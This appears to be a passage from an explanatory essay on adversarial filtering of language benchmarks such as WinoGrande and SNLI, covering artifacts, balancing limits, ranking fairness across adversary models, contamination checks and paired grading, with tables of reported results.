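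The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. The gain from seeing the premise fell when RoBERTa was the adversary model, which suggests that the filter also removed many examples that need both sentences. With the weakest adversary model, the gain rose from 20.6 to 25.3 points, as expected if a filter mainly removes examples that a model can answer from the hypothesis alone.

This comparison is imperfect because the three filtered datasets differ in size, from 92,000 to 138,000 training examples, and probably in how common each label is, which affects hypothesis-only scores. A weak adversary model can also miss patterns that a stronger one would find, as happened with SWAG. But for SNLI, the results suggest that filtering could have removed most of the artifacts visible in the hypothesis much more efficiently.

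### Treadmills and tomatoes

Le Bras and colleagues published six pairs that AFLite removed from SNLI and six that it kept, with two per label in each group. Several of the removed pairs contain familiar cues to the label. In one contradiction, a woman is preparing to run on a treadmill in the premise and to sleep on it in the hypothesis. In a neutral pair, three young men are watching tennis "because their brother is playing". SNLI's writers often added unsupported reasons like this one to make a hypothesis neutral.

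One removed pair seems to be mislabeled. Its premise is "The dog is catching a treat" and its hypothesis is "The cat is not catching a treat". The official label is contradiction, though a dog catching a treat implies nothing about a cat. "Cat" and "not" both suggest contradiction, so classifiers that rely on such words would predict the official label, and AFLite would remove the pair for being predictable, as its designers intended.

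Other removed pairs look sound. In one, the premise is that a little girl with a hat is sitting in the sand, and the hypothesis is that the girl is wearing a hat. The sentences share several words, a known shortcut to "entailment", but entailment is also the right answer. A test of inference should probably include a few examples like this.

The retained pairs are more varied, and Le Bras and colleagues consider them slightly more challenging and more nuanced. In the best example, people are throwing tomatoes at each other, which entails that they are having a food fight. The two sentences share few words, and a reader has to know what a food fight is. Other pairs are less useful because they are hard only in that their official labels are debatable. In one, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the label for "A man giving a speech" is neutral, though many readers would choose entailment.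 In another, a soccer player kicks the ball toward the goal, and the label for a player passing the ball is contradiction, though the kick could be a pass.

The twelve examples show that AFLite selects a mix of these types, but because they are few and hand-picked, they don't show how common each type is. The filtered dataset is also short of contradictions, which makes it a less informative test of that label even if every deleted example was rightly removed.

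### Skills that drop out of the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, turn this into a general objection. They call a benchmark valid if a clearly higher score on it is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. A valid benchmark's test examples must cover the full range of language used in the chosen setting, provide a plausible test of every relevant skill, and be free enough of artifacts that a model can't approach human scores without those skills.

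Adversarial filtering addresses only artifacts, and it can worsen a benchmark's coverage of the task. Bowman and Dahl accept that it can remove examples that are easy because of trivial artifacts, but they argue that it can also systematically remove examples of skills that the task requires and the adversary model has already mastered. If RoBERTa handles negation well, for example, a filter based on RoBERTa will delete most of the sound questions about negation. A later model could then handle negation very badly and still score almost as well. In their view, finding examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a useful benchmark.

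Bowman and Dahl add that unchecked filtering tends to make a dataset less diverse. Le Bras and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in ImageNet. In their examples of monarch butterflies and chickadees, the retained pictures vary more than the removed ones, both visually and in the similarity of their embeddings. The retained pictures include a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. The two claims are compatible. Removing many near-identical photos of a butterfly with its wings open makes the remaining photos more varied, but if too few ordinary photos are left, the test can no longer measure whether a model recognizes an ordinary butterfly.

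Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future filters should consider human performance before and after filtering. This comparison would reveal a build-up of mislabeled or confusing examples, as it did on SNLI, but not a loss of coverage. If the invented benchmark had no mislabeled questions, people who could answer everything would score 100% before and after filtering, even though the filter had deleted 500 sound questions. WinoGrande may be an example, since people scored 94.0% on the questions that remained after AFLite deleted three quarters of the pool.

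A simple way to restore lost coverage is to keep a random sample of the removed questions in the test and report its score separately. A model that did well on the retained questions but badly on the sample would be missing something basic. However, the sample would still contain artifacts. In the invented benchmark, about 37 of 100 questions drawn from the 800 removed would have a giveaway, so a high score on the sample would be weak evidence of ability. Bowman and Dahl prefer to have experts add examples where they see gaps, which takes more work but doesn't reintroduce the artifacts.

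### When is a pattern spurious?

So far, the distinction between an artifact and an honest clue has relied on intuition. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace it with a strict rule. They describe an example as a list of simple features, such as whether each word is present, and define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

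*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every feature *xᵢ*.

On this definition, any link between a single word and a label is spurious, even a sensible one. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and a program for sorting reviews should use it. But a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negative review. Gardner and colleagues argue that a test of language understanding should therefore not let a machine get the answer from that word alone.

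They also show why large datasets almost inevitably break the rule. In their model, a writer starts with balanced examples but rejects some of those that pair a feature with label 0, each with probability *r*. Among the examples with the feature, the share labeled 1 is then

1/(2 − *r*).

With no bias the share is 0.5. If the writer rejects one such example in ten, it is 0.526. To detect that, one can compare the gap from 0.5 with the variation expected by chance, using

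*z* = (share − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples with the feature. With 100 examples, *z* is about 0.5 and the bias is invisible. With 10,000, it is about 5.3 and the bias is unmistakable. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't dilute the artifact and makes it easier for a model to learn.

Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to about 28,000 words in SNLI and found far more artifacts than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to", which are linked to the neutral label. Models learn these associations. After ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was trained on SNLI, it was given single words as its only input. On average, it gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked.

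Gardner and colleagues' definition seems to support AFLite, since it treats every simple pattern as spurious. But its rule is about features of the text, while AFLite's classifiers use features that a network computes from all the words together. A sentence pair could satisfy the rule and still have an embedding from which a linear classifier can predict the right answer. Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary, and in AFLite the adversary model in effect determines what counts.

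*Competency Problems* calls it unsatisfying to delete whole examples because of one biased feature, especially when the bias is extreme. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a thorough filter could remove the word from the dataset, which could then no longer test whether a model understands it. But the paper also reports that the "ambiguous" examples *Dataset Cartography* selects from SNLI, after the labels are balanced, contain many fewer word artifacts, both weak and strong, than a random sample of the same size. The paper did not test AFLite, but this result shows that choosing examples by a model's behavior can remove artifacts that nobody has listed.

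### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing single-word patterns is not enough and that removing every pattern would leave nothing to learn. To show that single words are not enough, they use a training set of four tiny reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
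| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets the competency rule. A model can still label every example correctly by memorizing that "very good" is positive, but it will then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing word pairs too, and the same problem would then arise with longer phrases.

Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function to show that too much balancing removes useful information. XOR takes two binary digits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so neither digit predicts the result by itself, but the two together determine it. Balancing pairs of digits would mean adding each pair again with the opposite answer. The pair 0 and 1, for example, would appear once with the answer 1 and once with the answer 0, and no model could learn the function. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has *n* features, balancing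 every combination of up to *n* features destroys all the information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious patterns and keep enough of the useful ones.

They count filtering as a form of balancing and expect it to move toward this limit as adversary models improve, because stronger models detect subtler patterns. In principle, AFLite with linear classifiers and a threshold of 0.75 stops well short of the limit, but how far short in practice depends on the embeddings. Linear classifiers given only the two digits of an XOR problem could not predict the answer, so AFLite would remove few, if any, examples. If the adversary model had learned XOR, its embeddings would contain the answer, and AFLite would filter out examples of the task itself as if they contained artifacts.

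Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because understanding language depends on knowing what is usually true. Someone who hears that a person received a gift will assume that the person is happy, unless something suggests otherwise. An elephant is normally taller than a zebra, although one can imagine exceptions. Models and people that rely on such defaults will sometimes be wrong, but they would do worse without them.

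The WinoGrande pair about the climbers depends on this kind of default. Filtering out such defaults as contamination removes some of the common sense that the benchmark was built to measure.

The argument is stronger for training data than for tests, because a model should learn the defaults, but a test can reasonably favor questions where the default isn't enough. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some spurious patterns and can improve generalization, and they cite the AFLite results as evidence. They claim that balancing can't remove all of these patterns without serious losses.

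### Without the shortcut, does a model learn the skill?

AFLite's supporters could reply that losing some good examples is worthwhile if models then have to learn the real task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested a similar idea on six small tasks in which they controlled every shortcut. One of the two shortcuts in each dataset was a telltale word or number, which they tried to stop the model from using. The other was a match between the two inputs, which they left alone to represent an unnoticed artifact.

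Their main experiments kept all the data and changed how BERT learned from it. One method gives less weight to examples with the known shortcut. Another, product of experts, trains the main model alongside a second one that already uses the shortcut, so the main model gains little by learning it too. The hardest language task came from DPR, the collection of pronoun problems written by undergraduates.

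| Pronoun task | Ordinary training | Less weight on shortcut examples | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the known shortcut | 92% | 47% | 48% |
| Answers that follow the hidden shortcut | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with neither shortcut present | 50% | 51% | 51% |

In the two shortcut rows, 50% means the shortcut has no influence. Both methods stopped BERT from using the known shortcut, but it then relied entirely on the hidden one and learned nothing about pronouns. Even when Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden shortcut, BERT's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%. A third method, which makes the model less confident on biased examples, did not push BERT toward the hidden shortcut on this task, but did not teach it the task either. On an easier task about "and" and "or", BERT got nearly everything right with or without these methods. Blocking a shortcut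 seems to help only when the model can learn the alternative.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested filtering on a task about synonyms and antonyms, deleting all the training examples that contained the known shortcut. As the shortcut became more common, filtering lost more accuracy than any other method because fewer examples were left. When they added wrong labels, the filtered model relied on the hidden shortcut more than models trained with the other methods did. This filter targeted only the known shortcut. AFLite might have done better, because its classifiers could have detected both shortcuts if both were easy to read from the embeddings.

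Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, worry that filtering hides subtle artifacts in the training data, so researchers can no longer see how models handle them. They did the reverse of AFLite. They grouped similar MultiNLI examples and removed the exceptions, those whose label differed from the most common one in their group, from the training set. They then tested models on exceptions of the same kind. RoBERTa scored 50.5% on them, compared with 71.9% when trained on a random subset of about the same size. Restoring a small number of exceptions to the training set helped a great deal, but further gains required many more.

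## Can models be compared fairly on a filtered test?

A test whose scores are too low can still help people choose between models if it ranks them correctly. Filtering could change the ranking if the remaining questions are unusually hard for one model. This is a concern for WinoGrande because RoBERTa supplied the embeddings for the filter and was also evaluated on the test. Phang and colleagues investigated the problem in 2021 and took the view that an adversarially built test should ideally be harder for every model, whichever one was used for filtering.

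### Filtering only the test

Dataset makers normally run AFLite on a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues trained the evaluated models on unfiltered data, so any change in score had to come from the choice of test questions.

Their version runs AFLite on the training examples as usual, but only to produce the classifiers. In each round, the 64 classifiers also predict the answers to every remaining test example. AFLite then removes all test examples with a predictability score of at least 0.75, however many there are.

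Because the classifiers never train on test examples, each test example gets 64 votes in every round. WinoGrande's questions got only about 12 votes each near the end of filtering, so the test examples' scores are less noisy.

Without a cap, the filter could leave only questions on which a cue misleads. In the earlier example, 100 questions share a cue that gives away 80 of the answers, and the filter would delete all 80 of those questions from the test in the first round. Later rounds wouldn't restore the balance, because the classifiers learn from the training examples, where gradual removal makes the cue useless instead of reversing it. A model that had learned the cue from the full training data would get the remaining 20 questions wrong.

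### Eighteen models in two roles

The 18 pretrained models ranged from a tiny relative of RoBERTa to several large versions of DeBERTa. Each served as an adversary model and as a test-taker on four tasks: MultiNLI, SNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. For the first role, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small sample, which was 10% of the training data for the two inference tasks and 5,000 examples for the other two. For the second role, they fine-tuned a separate copy on the training set. They did both three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. With 18 filtered versions of each test and 18 test-takers, this makes 324 pairings per task. (They took the filter's settings from the original papers, though their values of *t* for SNLI and MultiNLI are the other way round from those in the 2020 paper.)

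In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples, and stronger adversary models tended to remove more. Later rounds removed far fewer, so on test data AFLite behaves much like a single-pass filter, even though repeated rescoring is what distinguishes it from simpler filters.

Stronger adversary models also lowered all models' scores. The strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3, produced the MultiNLI test mentioned earlier, on which no model scored above 45% and guessing would give about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even with this adversary. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tasks were still hard enough for the models that the linear classifiers couldn't identify as many easy questions.

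The weakest models were a partial exception, since their scores rose slightly on three of the tasks as the adversary models got stronger. One explanation from Phang and colleagues resembles the problem with the shared cue. A weak adversary model relies on simple shortcuts, so its filter keeps questions where those shortcuts fail, and other weak models score below chance on those questions. A stronger adversary model can answer some of them, so its filter removes them.

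### Questions that people disagree about

Each validation example in MultiNLI and SNLI has five human labels, and the majority label is the official answer. Phang and colleagues used these validation sets as their test sets, so they could check how much the human labelers agreed on the examples that AFLite kept.

| Adversary model | MultiNLI, removed in first round | MultiNLI, retained | SNLI, retained |
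|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 90.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 91.0% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Annotator agreement was always about 90% on the examples removed in the first round, but it fell on the retained examples as the adversary model got stronger. Le Bras and colleagues had seen a similar fall on SNLI. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

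An agreement rate of 73.2% is low, given that the minimum possible is 60%, because at least three of the five labels had to match for an example to have an official answer. At most a third of the retained examples could have been unanimous, and only if all the others split three to two. When an example split that way, a model gets no credit for giving the answer that two of the five people chose. Comparisons between models therefore depend heavily on which ones match narrow majorities.

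### Are the unstable rankings noise or bias?

On all four tasks, the models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary model. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did well on the full test still tended to outrank those that did badly. On MultiNLI and SNLI, strong filters changed the ranking much more. This could mean that each filter is biased against particular models, or that the scores are too close together for the ranking to mean much.

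Sampling error gives a sense of the second possibility. If a model has a true accuracy of *p* and answers *N* questions, its measured score has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

With 500 questions left and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 44%. After strong filtering, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, so this interval covers most of their range. Models next to each other in the ranking are on average only 0.6 points apart.

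Giving all the models the same questions helps somewhat, because an unusually hard selection lowers every model's score. For example, when Ovcharov scored models on 8,128 Ukrainian exam questions instead of a sample of 400, the scores all shifted in the same direction by about a point. When two models are compared, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap. If those make up 30% of the 500, the standard error of the gap is √(0.3/500), or 2.4 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points can't reliably rank the two. Confirming a gap of 0.6 points would take about 32,000 questions.

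The agreement rates can be used to estimate how many questions were left. On MultiNLI with the strongest adversary model, agreement was 90.6% for the examples removed in the first round and 73% to 74% for the rest. These average out to the overall 88.5% only if the first round removed about seven examples in eight. MultiNLI's usual validation set has about 9,800 examples, so at most about 1,250 remained, and the standard error of a model's score is at least 1.4 points. If 18 models with identical ability made unrelated mistakes on 1,250 questions, the best and worst would typically score about 5 points apart. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the noise, and averaging over several runs reduces it further, but noise could still explain much of the reshuffling.

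Phang and colleagues compared each adversary model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test it had filtered. Nearly every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. (The weakest couldn't fall because they were already last.) Random reshuffling can't explain this, because it would have moved models in the lower half up more often than down. The copy that took the test was trained separately from the copy that did the filtering, so the penalty must come from what the two copies shared, above all their pretraining.

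An extreme example shows how this can happen between equally accurate models. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of those questions are the same. If a filter keeps only the 200 questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, because B answers the other 80 correctly. Filtering on B's errors instead gives B 0% and A 40%.

A model can fall several places without losing much accuracy. On the full SNLI test, the models in sixth to eleventh place were within 0.8 points of each other. The study clearly shows a penalty, but ranks alone exaggerate it when scores are this close.

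Tests that people write to fool a particular model seem to have the same problem. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Few such datasets exist, so this is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments. In a 2022 abstract, Phang and colleagues added TextFooler, which alters existing examples until a model gets them wrong, and again reported that rankings could depend on the adversary model.

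### Does this happen with large language models?

The largest of the 18 models had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most were encoders, which turn text into embeddings but don't write text. Phang and colleagues left out GPT-3 and other models that generate text, and they trained every model on the task before testing it. Today's chatbots usually answer without such training, so they can't learn a dataset's cues from its training examples. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with large language models, but tests built in other ways provide some evidence.

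The most detailed test of whether filtering penalizes the models used as filters comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that includes a grammar test in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Burkert and colleagues then took one company at a time, kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four models, and measured how much more that company's models gained from the change than other companies' models did. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

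| Company | Extra gain when its own model had no say |
|---|---|
| Meta | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | +0.07 |
| xAI | +0.07 |
| Google | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | −0.01 |

The gains for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are substantial on a test where the best score is 0.36. Grok 4.1 Fast, the xAI model that helped select the sentences, isn't in the ranking. xAI's whole gain comes from the related models Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so the selection can penalize models that had no part in it. Google's and OpenAI's models, which include some of the highest scorers, were hardly affected. The analysis can't remove every influence on the selection, because two newer models from Google and OpenAI broke ties in the final round.

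Choosing hard items can also change the measured gap between models. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36 on the grammar test and GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 0.18. On 541 other sentences, each missed by at most one of the five models, they scored 0.89 and 0.90. These sentences may be too easy to separate two strong models. But someone who saw only the first pair of scores could conclude that one model is much worse at grammar in general, when the gap is confined to unusually difficult sentences.

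Ovcharov's exam questions give less reason to worry that filtering is unfair to the model used as the filter. Ovcharov removed questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. When shown the questions too, Haiku scored 80.5% on a sample of the removed items and 57.5% on a sample of the retained ones, a difference of 23 points. Three of the other 12 models had larger differences, so the filter doesn't seem to have put Haiku at a unique disadvantage. This may be because Ovcharov filtered on guesses made without the question, whereas AFLite's embeddings usually come from the whole example.

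With the questions hidden, the filtering showed some sign of bias. Models whose guesses matched Haiku's more often tended to lose more from it, with a correlation of 0.89 across 12 models. The correlation drops to 0.58 without one model that chose option A 92% of the time.

AFLite doesn't always change model rankings much. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to filter TruthfulQA, the order of the models stayed close to the original. The embedding model they used for filtering wasn't one of the models being compared.

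### What would make the comparison fairer?

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different adversary models, or weighting the scores from several filtered versions of a test, which should spread the penalty more evenly. Ovcharov also recommends using models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark screened with four models, offers some support. Models outside the screening group correctly answered 29% of the questions that none of the four could answer (only 33 questions), 41% of those that one could, and 59% of those that two could. The difficulty therefore carried over to other models, but this doesn't show whether the test was fair to the four screening models.

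Using a mixed group of adversary models doesn't remove the penalty. In the grammar benchmark, three of the five companies still had a penalty. Adding adversary models also takes more computation and doesn't reduce the share of disputed questions. Phang and colleagues found that agreement fell whichever adversary model they used, so it would probably still fall if they combined the models.

They also advise against using the adversary model's own score to judge how hard the filtered test is. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) leaves its reference models out of the main results for the opposite reason. Its items had to be solvable by a reference model, which would give that model an unfair advantage. The Grok results suggest that related models may also need to be left out, but it isn't obvious which models count as related.

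Excluding whole model families would remove leading models from the comparison, because benchmark makers often use those models to select or adjust questions. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), researchers made each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test of 2,500 questions, excluded any question that a leading model at the time could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This selection partly caused those models' low initial scores, and it might give a newer model from another company an advantage over their successors.

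The effect can also carry over to later models. TruthfulQA discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then added questions written without this filter. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), two later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. Some of that gap may exist because the filtered questions are harder in general. The version of GPT-3 used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can apply the same filter to new questions.

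For disputed examples, Phang and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with the full spread of human labels. If three people chose "entailment" and two chose "neutral", a model would score best by giving those labels probabilities of 60% and 40%. It would no longer have to predict which label had the narrow majority. But five labels are too few to measure the spread well. If 60% of all readers would choose "entailment", the share in a random group of five has a standard error of 22 points. With 100 labels per example, the standard error would be about 5 points, but labeling would cost 20 times as much. Careless answers would also count as real disagreement. A test scored this way could still be harder for the model used to filter it.

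Human answers can also help to check whether a test is hard for models but not for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) introduces AdvScore, a measure based on a statistical model of how people and AI systems answer the same questions. A question that people answer easily and many different models miss is much better evidence of a gap between people and models than one that both get wrong. AdvScore needs human answers as well as model answers, which limited the datasets the paper could compare.

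## What does a WinoGrande score tell us now?

In 2019, the best model scored 15 points below people on WinoGrande, but most of that gap was gone by early 2021. Lin, Yang and colleagues reported in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (2020) that T5, a Google network that turns one text into another, reached 84.6% in March 2020. Kocijan and colleagues list two later systems built on T5. One, which also trained on question-answering datasets, scored 89.4%. The other, UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other commonsense benchmarks and scored 91.2%, about three points below people.

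These systems all trained on WinoGrande's own training questions. Large language models usually don't train on them and instead get a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot testing) or none (zero-shot). *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a few-shot score of 87.5% for GPT-4, from 2023.

Some developers still publish WinoGrande scores in 2026, mainly for base models, which are trained on a large body of text but not yet turned into chatbots. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes the benchmark, as do *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), both from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

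| Model | Year of report | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Few-shot | 77.7% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 2020 | Fine-tuned | 84.6% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Fine-tuned | 91.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Few-shot | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.5, base | 2026 | Few-shot | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base | 2026 | Zero-shot | 81.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, base | 2026 | Few-shot | 79.1% |

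The 2026 models score lower than UNICORN did five years earlier, but this doesn't make them worse at the task, because fine-tuning on the benchmark can raise a model's score substantially. Lin and colleagues measured this effect in T5. On WinoGrande's development questions, it scored 60.8% with no training on the benchmark, 71.8% after fine-tuning on the smallest of the benchmark's five training sets and 85.4% after fine-tuning on the largest.

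Even the zero-shot score depended on how T5's output was converted into an answer. T5 labeled each option separately, and when both got the same label, option 1 counted as its answer. This rule gave a score of 50.6%, no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities behind the two labels instead raised the same model's score by ten points.

### Which questions are the models answering?

WinoGrande's makers never published the answers to its 1,767 test questions, so a model can get a test score only through their leaderboard. The 1,267 development questions and their answers are public, and most of the recent scores come from them. For example, *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) follows the definitions in a widely used evaluation program, which scores models on the development set.

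Model reports often don't specify which set they used, but readers may be able to work it out from the score. NVIDIA reports 85.24% for GLM-4.5, which is 1,080 correct answers out of the 1,267 questions in the development set. No whole number of correct answers out of the test set's 1,767 gives that percentage. All seven WinoGrande scores in NVIDIA's two reports fit the development set.

Development scores can be slightly too high, because researchers use the same questions to make choices about a model. Lin and colleagues saved T5 at regular intervals during training and kept the version that did best on the development set. Its development score was higher than its test score for every size of training set, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

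### Why a 2019 filter doesn't hold back later models

AFLite filtered WinoGrande against one lightly trained RoBERTa model, so the remaining questions may not be hard for a different network. A later model may score well because it picks up cues that RoBERTa's embeddings didn't represent in a simple form, because its training text included the questions and their answers, or because it has the skill the benchmark was meant to test.

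Lin and colleagues wrote that their result could mean either that WinoGrande still contained biases that a more sophisticated model could exploit, or that the field was making at least some progress in commonsense reasoning. Researchers had long assumed that common sense is hard for machines because nobody writes it down. Lin and colleagues wondered whether a large enough collection of text does contain it, for example in someone's description of trying to stuff a tuba into a backpack.

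### The same questions in other words

A model that has the skill WinoGrande tests should do about as well when the questions are reworded. Gevers and colleagues reworded the whole development set so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. In one original, someone making frosting needs pudding from a store 15 minutes away, but a store 5 minutes away sells ready-made frosting. The original ends "The _ was closer," and the new version ends "so the closer choice was the _". Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, proposed rewordings, and the researchers picked the best one for each sentence. They had to write or correct 433 of the rewordings by hand.

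All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the reworded questions.

| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66% | 56% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 60% | 53% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66% | 54% |
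| OPT, 13 billion | 65% | 56% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% |

Gevers and colleagues take this as a sign that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning and that AFLite's filtering may no longer be effective. The experiment can't establish that because, as they acknowledge, they changed the scoring method along with the wording. In the original format, they insert each option and compare the probability the model assigns to the words that follow, which are "was closer" in both cases. In the new format, they compare the probabilities of "pudding" and "frosting" themselves, so the more common word has an advantage regardless of what the sentence means. They consider the new method a better measure of whether a model has worked out the reference. They plan a third version that changes the wording but keeps the old scoring, which would separate the two effects.

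The rewording may also have introduced some errors. One worked example in the instructions to the language models reverses the answer. In the original, a woman with a new dress and an old hat figures that one of them will be less noticeable, presumably the hat. In the reworded version, one will be more noticeable, so the answer becomes the dress. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 reworded sentences, but only for grammar and the position of the blank. Still, reversed answers are unlikely to explain most of the drop. They would have to affect about 14% of the questions to account for the largest Llama 2 model's result, and 29% to account for the smallest one's, and the researchers would have had to miss them when they looked at every sentence.

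The largest Gemma 2 model's score is also odd. It got 66% on the original questions, 8 points below a model a third of its size, while Google, its developer, reports 83.7%. The Llama 2 scores are close to the published ones, so the problem seems specific to that Gemma model.

Gevers and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the questions by the kind of knowledge they require: physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial. Its choices agreed substantially with a person's on a sample of 100. They dropped a sixth category, causal, because it fit every question. Most questions are physical or social. The largest Llama 2 model scored 75% to 79% on all five kinds, but rewording lowered its score by 11 points on social questions and only 4 on physical ones. In every category, rewording lowered the score of at least one model, and the easiest category differed between model families, so the drop doesn't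 come from one missing area of knowledge.

### Have the models seen the answers?

To test for memorization, Gevers and colleagues searched two public collections of training text for complete questions from the development set. The Pile, which the Pythia models trained on, contained none. RedPajama, which they used as a stand-in for the training data of the first Llama models, contained 22, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22. That is too few questions to rule out a real advantage, but they make up only 1.7% of the set, so memorizing them could have raised a score by at most 1.7 points.

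As the Pythia models grew from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, their accuracy on the original questions rose from 54% to 63%, while their accuracy on the reworded ones stayed at 52% or 53%. The larger models did better only in the original format, and copies of the questions in their training text can't be the reason.

Gevers and colleagues also answered and reworded 100 questions from the hidden test set themselves. Rewording lowered the average accuracy of the ten models in the table by 9 points, both on these questions and on the public development set. If memorized answers had caused the drop, it should have been smaller on the hidden questions. On 100 questions from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, rewording lowered average accuracy by 24 points. Memorization may well contribute to that drop, because over half of the older collection appears in RedPajama.

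Contamination is harder to rule out for newer models. OpenAI reported that about 0.9% of a sample of WinoGrande questions appeared in GPT-4's training data, but many developers don't disclose their data, and searches for exact text miss rewordings. A developer could also include WinoGrande's 40,000 public training questions in a model's later training without using any development questions. A score reported as "few-shot" would then reflect fine-tuning on the benchmark.

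### Getting both twins right

Grading twin sentences together discounts some cues without rewriting anything. A model must get both answers right to earn a point, so the expected score from guessing falls from 50% to ½ × ½ = 25%.

In *Back to Square One*, paired grading lowered the fine-tuned RoBERTa's score from 71.5% to 58.5%, so RoBERTa got exactly one twin right in 26% of pairs and both wrong in 15.5%. A model that knew the answers to about 45% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score about the same. On that reading, RoBERTa could reliably solve fewer than half of the pairs, despite its single-question score of 71.5%.

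*Back to Square One* also applied paired grading to its partial-input controls. With both candidates deleted, as in "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the fine-tuned RoBERTa got 31.1% of WinoGrande pairs right. With only the part of the sentence that contains the blank, it got 22.3%. On the original Winograd Schema Challenge, it got 40.4% and 33.9% under the same conditions. The WinoGrande scores are much closer to the 25% expected from guessing, but a newer network might find cues in these fragments that RoBERTa missed.

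The lowest scores came from models with no training on the task. For these tests, the researchers filled in the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the twins, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" for the trophy, and again for the suitcase. RoBERTa chose correctly 54.9% of the time but got both right in only 12.5% of pairs, half the 25% expected from guessing. Together, these scores mean it picked the same word for both twins in about 85% of pairs. It mostly chose whichever word had the higher probability in general, regardless of the object.

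*Back to Square One* concludes that whatever common sense the models showed came from WinoGrande's training questions. It argues that these are the wrong place to learn common sense, because a question about a steel property and a wooden one can teach a model that steel is hard but nothing about styrofoam. The paper recommends using WinoGrande for testing, not training. It also concedes that the steel question is unnaturally worded, and that part of what fine-tuning did may have been to get models used to odd prose.

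A model's single-question score limits its paired score. If it answers 85% of paired questions correctly, it gets both twins right in between 70% and 85% of pairs. The NVIDIA and DeepSeek reports give only single-question accuracy, so we don't know where their models fall in such a range.

### Does solving the sentences take common sense?

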